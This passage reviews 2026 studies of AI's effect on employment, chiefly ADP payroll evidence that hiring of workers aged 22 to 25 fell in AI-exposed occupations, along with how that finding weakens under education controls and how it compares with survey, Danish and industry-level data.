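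The contract between an employer and its AI supplier usually decides which company may learn from employees' work, but the employees are not a party to it. They would need their own contract, perhaps negotiated through a union, to get a veto over this use or a share of the income from it. A professional association could go further and own a model trained on its members' work, using federated learning to avoid pooling their records.

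### Employment since ChatGPT

The employment studies of 2026 measure exposure to current AI, mostly frozen models. An exposure score estimates how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could speed up or take over. Receptionists get the same score whether their hotels rent one shared model or train their own, so these studies cannot separate the effects of the two architectures. To do that, researchers would need to know which employers use AI that learns from work done elsewhere, and compare how quickly jobs change at those employers and at others.

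The most detailed evidence comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* uses records from ADP, a large US payroll company, for between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that were in the data for the whole period from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into fifths by exposure to AI and tracks employment after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

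They found no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). This gap had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

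The gap came from reduced hiring rather than dismissals. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell at least as much in exposed occupations as in others. Base pay changed little, although the data leave out bonuses and shares. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly used Claude to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where they mostly used it to assist their own work.

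Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures more easily than knowledge gained through practice. Employment grew faster for experienced workers in occupations that depend on practical knowledge. If this explanation is right, a central learner that learns from practice could affect workers whom current AI has not. But the comparison does not show that AI caused the difference, and for beginners the difference largely disappears when the researchers control for education.

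The main result is also weaker when education is taken into account. The table compares young workers' employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths, using firms with records since 2018.

| What the comparison allows for | Gap in employment growth | Statistically significant at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 percentage points | Yes |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | Yes |
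| Working from home | −15.2 | Yes |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | No |
| All three | −8.0 | No |

It is hard to tell whether the smaller figures are better. They are if something other than AI harmed young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI is good at exactly the knowledge that people learn at college, allowing for education removes part of AI's own effect. Another study by Lambert and Schindler found that working from home explained much more of the change in employment than it does in this one.

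Some of the decline also began before ChatGPT. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, gaining about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020. They have since lost about 30, leaving them about 17 points below where they started. The fall also continued into 2026, which is further evidence against a simple return to normal.

The AI employment gap for young workers is much smaller in national survey data. By 2024 it was 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, with a margin of error that includes zero, against 13.2 points in comparable ADP figures. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, say the difference between the two sources is concentrated in education, health care and public administration, and comes partly from changes in how the survey weights its answers. They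 call their results descriptive rather than causal.

Other studies find less of an effect. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) summarises work by Humlum and Vestergaard, who linked Danish workers' use of chatbots to official records and found no effect on earnings or hours, though workplaces that adopted chatbots reorganised tasks and created new AI-related roles. The earnings of people who already have jobs reveal little about beginners who were not hired. Chandar, who co-wrote *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, had earlier found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations in the Current Population Survey, the main US household survey of employment. That survey has few young people in each occupation, so it could miss a change confined to them.

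*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) finds that wages grew more slowly in US occupations more exposed to AI, but it finds no significant relationship between exposure and employment growth. Each extra point on its exposure score was associated with 6.5 percentage points less wage growth. However, 3.9 of those percentage points match a trend from 2015 to 2019, before generative AI, and the remaining 2.7 are not statistically significant.

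Industry totals show no decline either. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) compares 72 US industries up to the first quarter of 2026. Workplaces that existed before ChatGPT had lost jobs equal to 13.6% of 2019 employment, but no faster than in 2019–2022, and new workplaces added more jobs than these had lost. Payroll fell, however, in computer systems design, the industry most exposed to language models. According to the study, a slow effect and no effect would look the same in industry payrolls at this stage. If AI is slowly reducing the need for workers, the change should appear first within occupations and in the hiring of beginners, where *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* found it.
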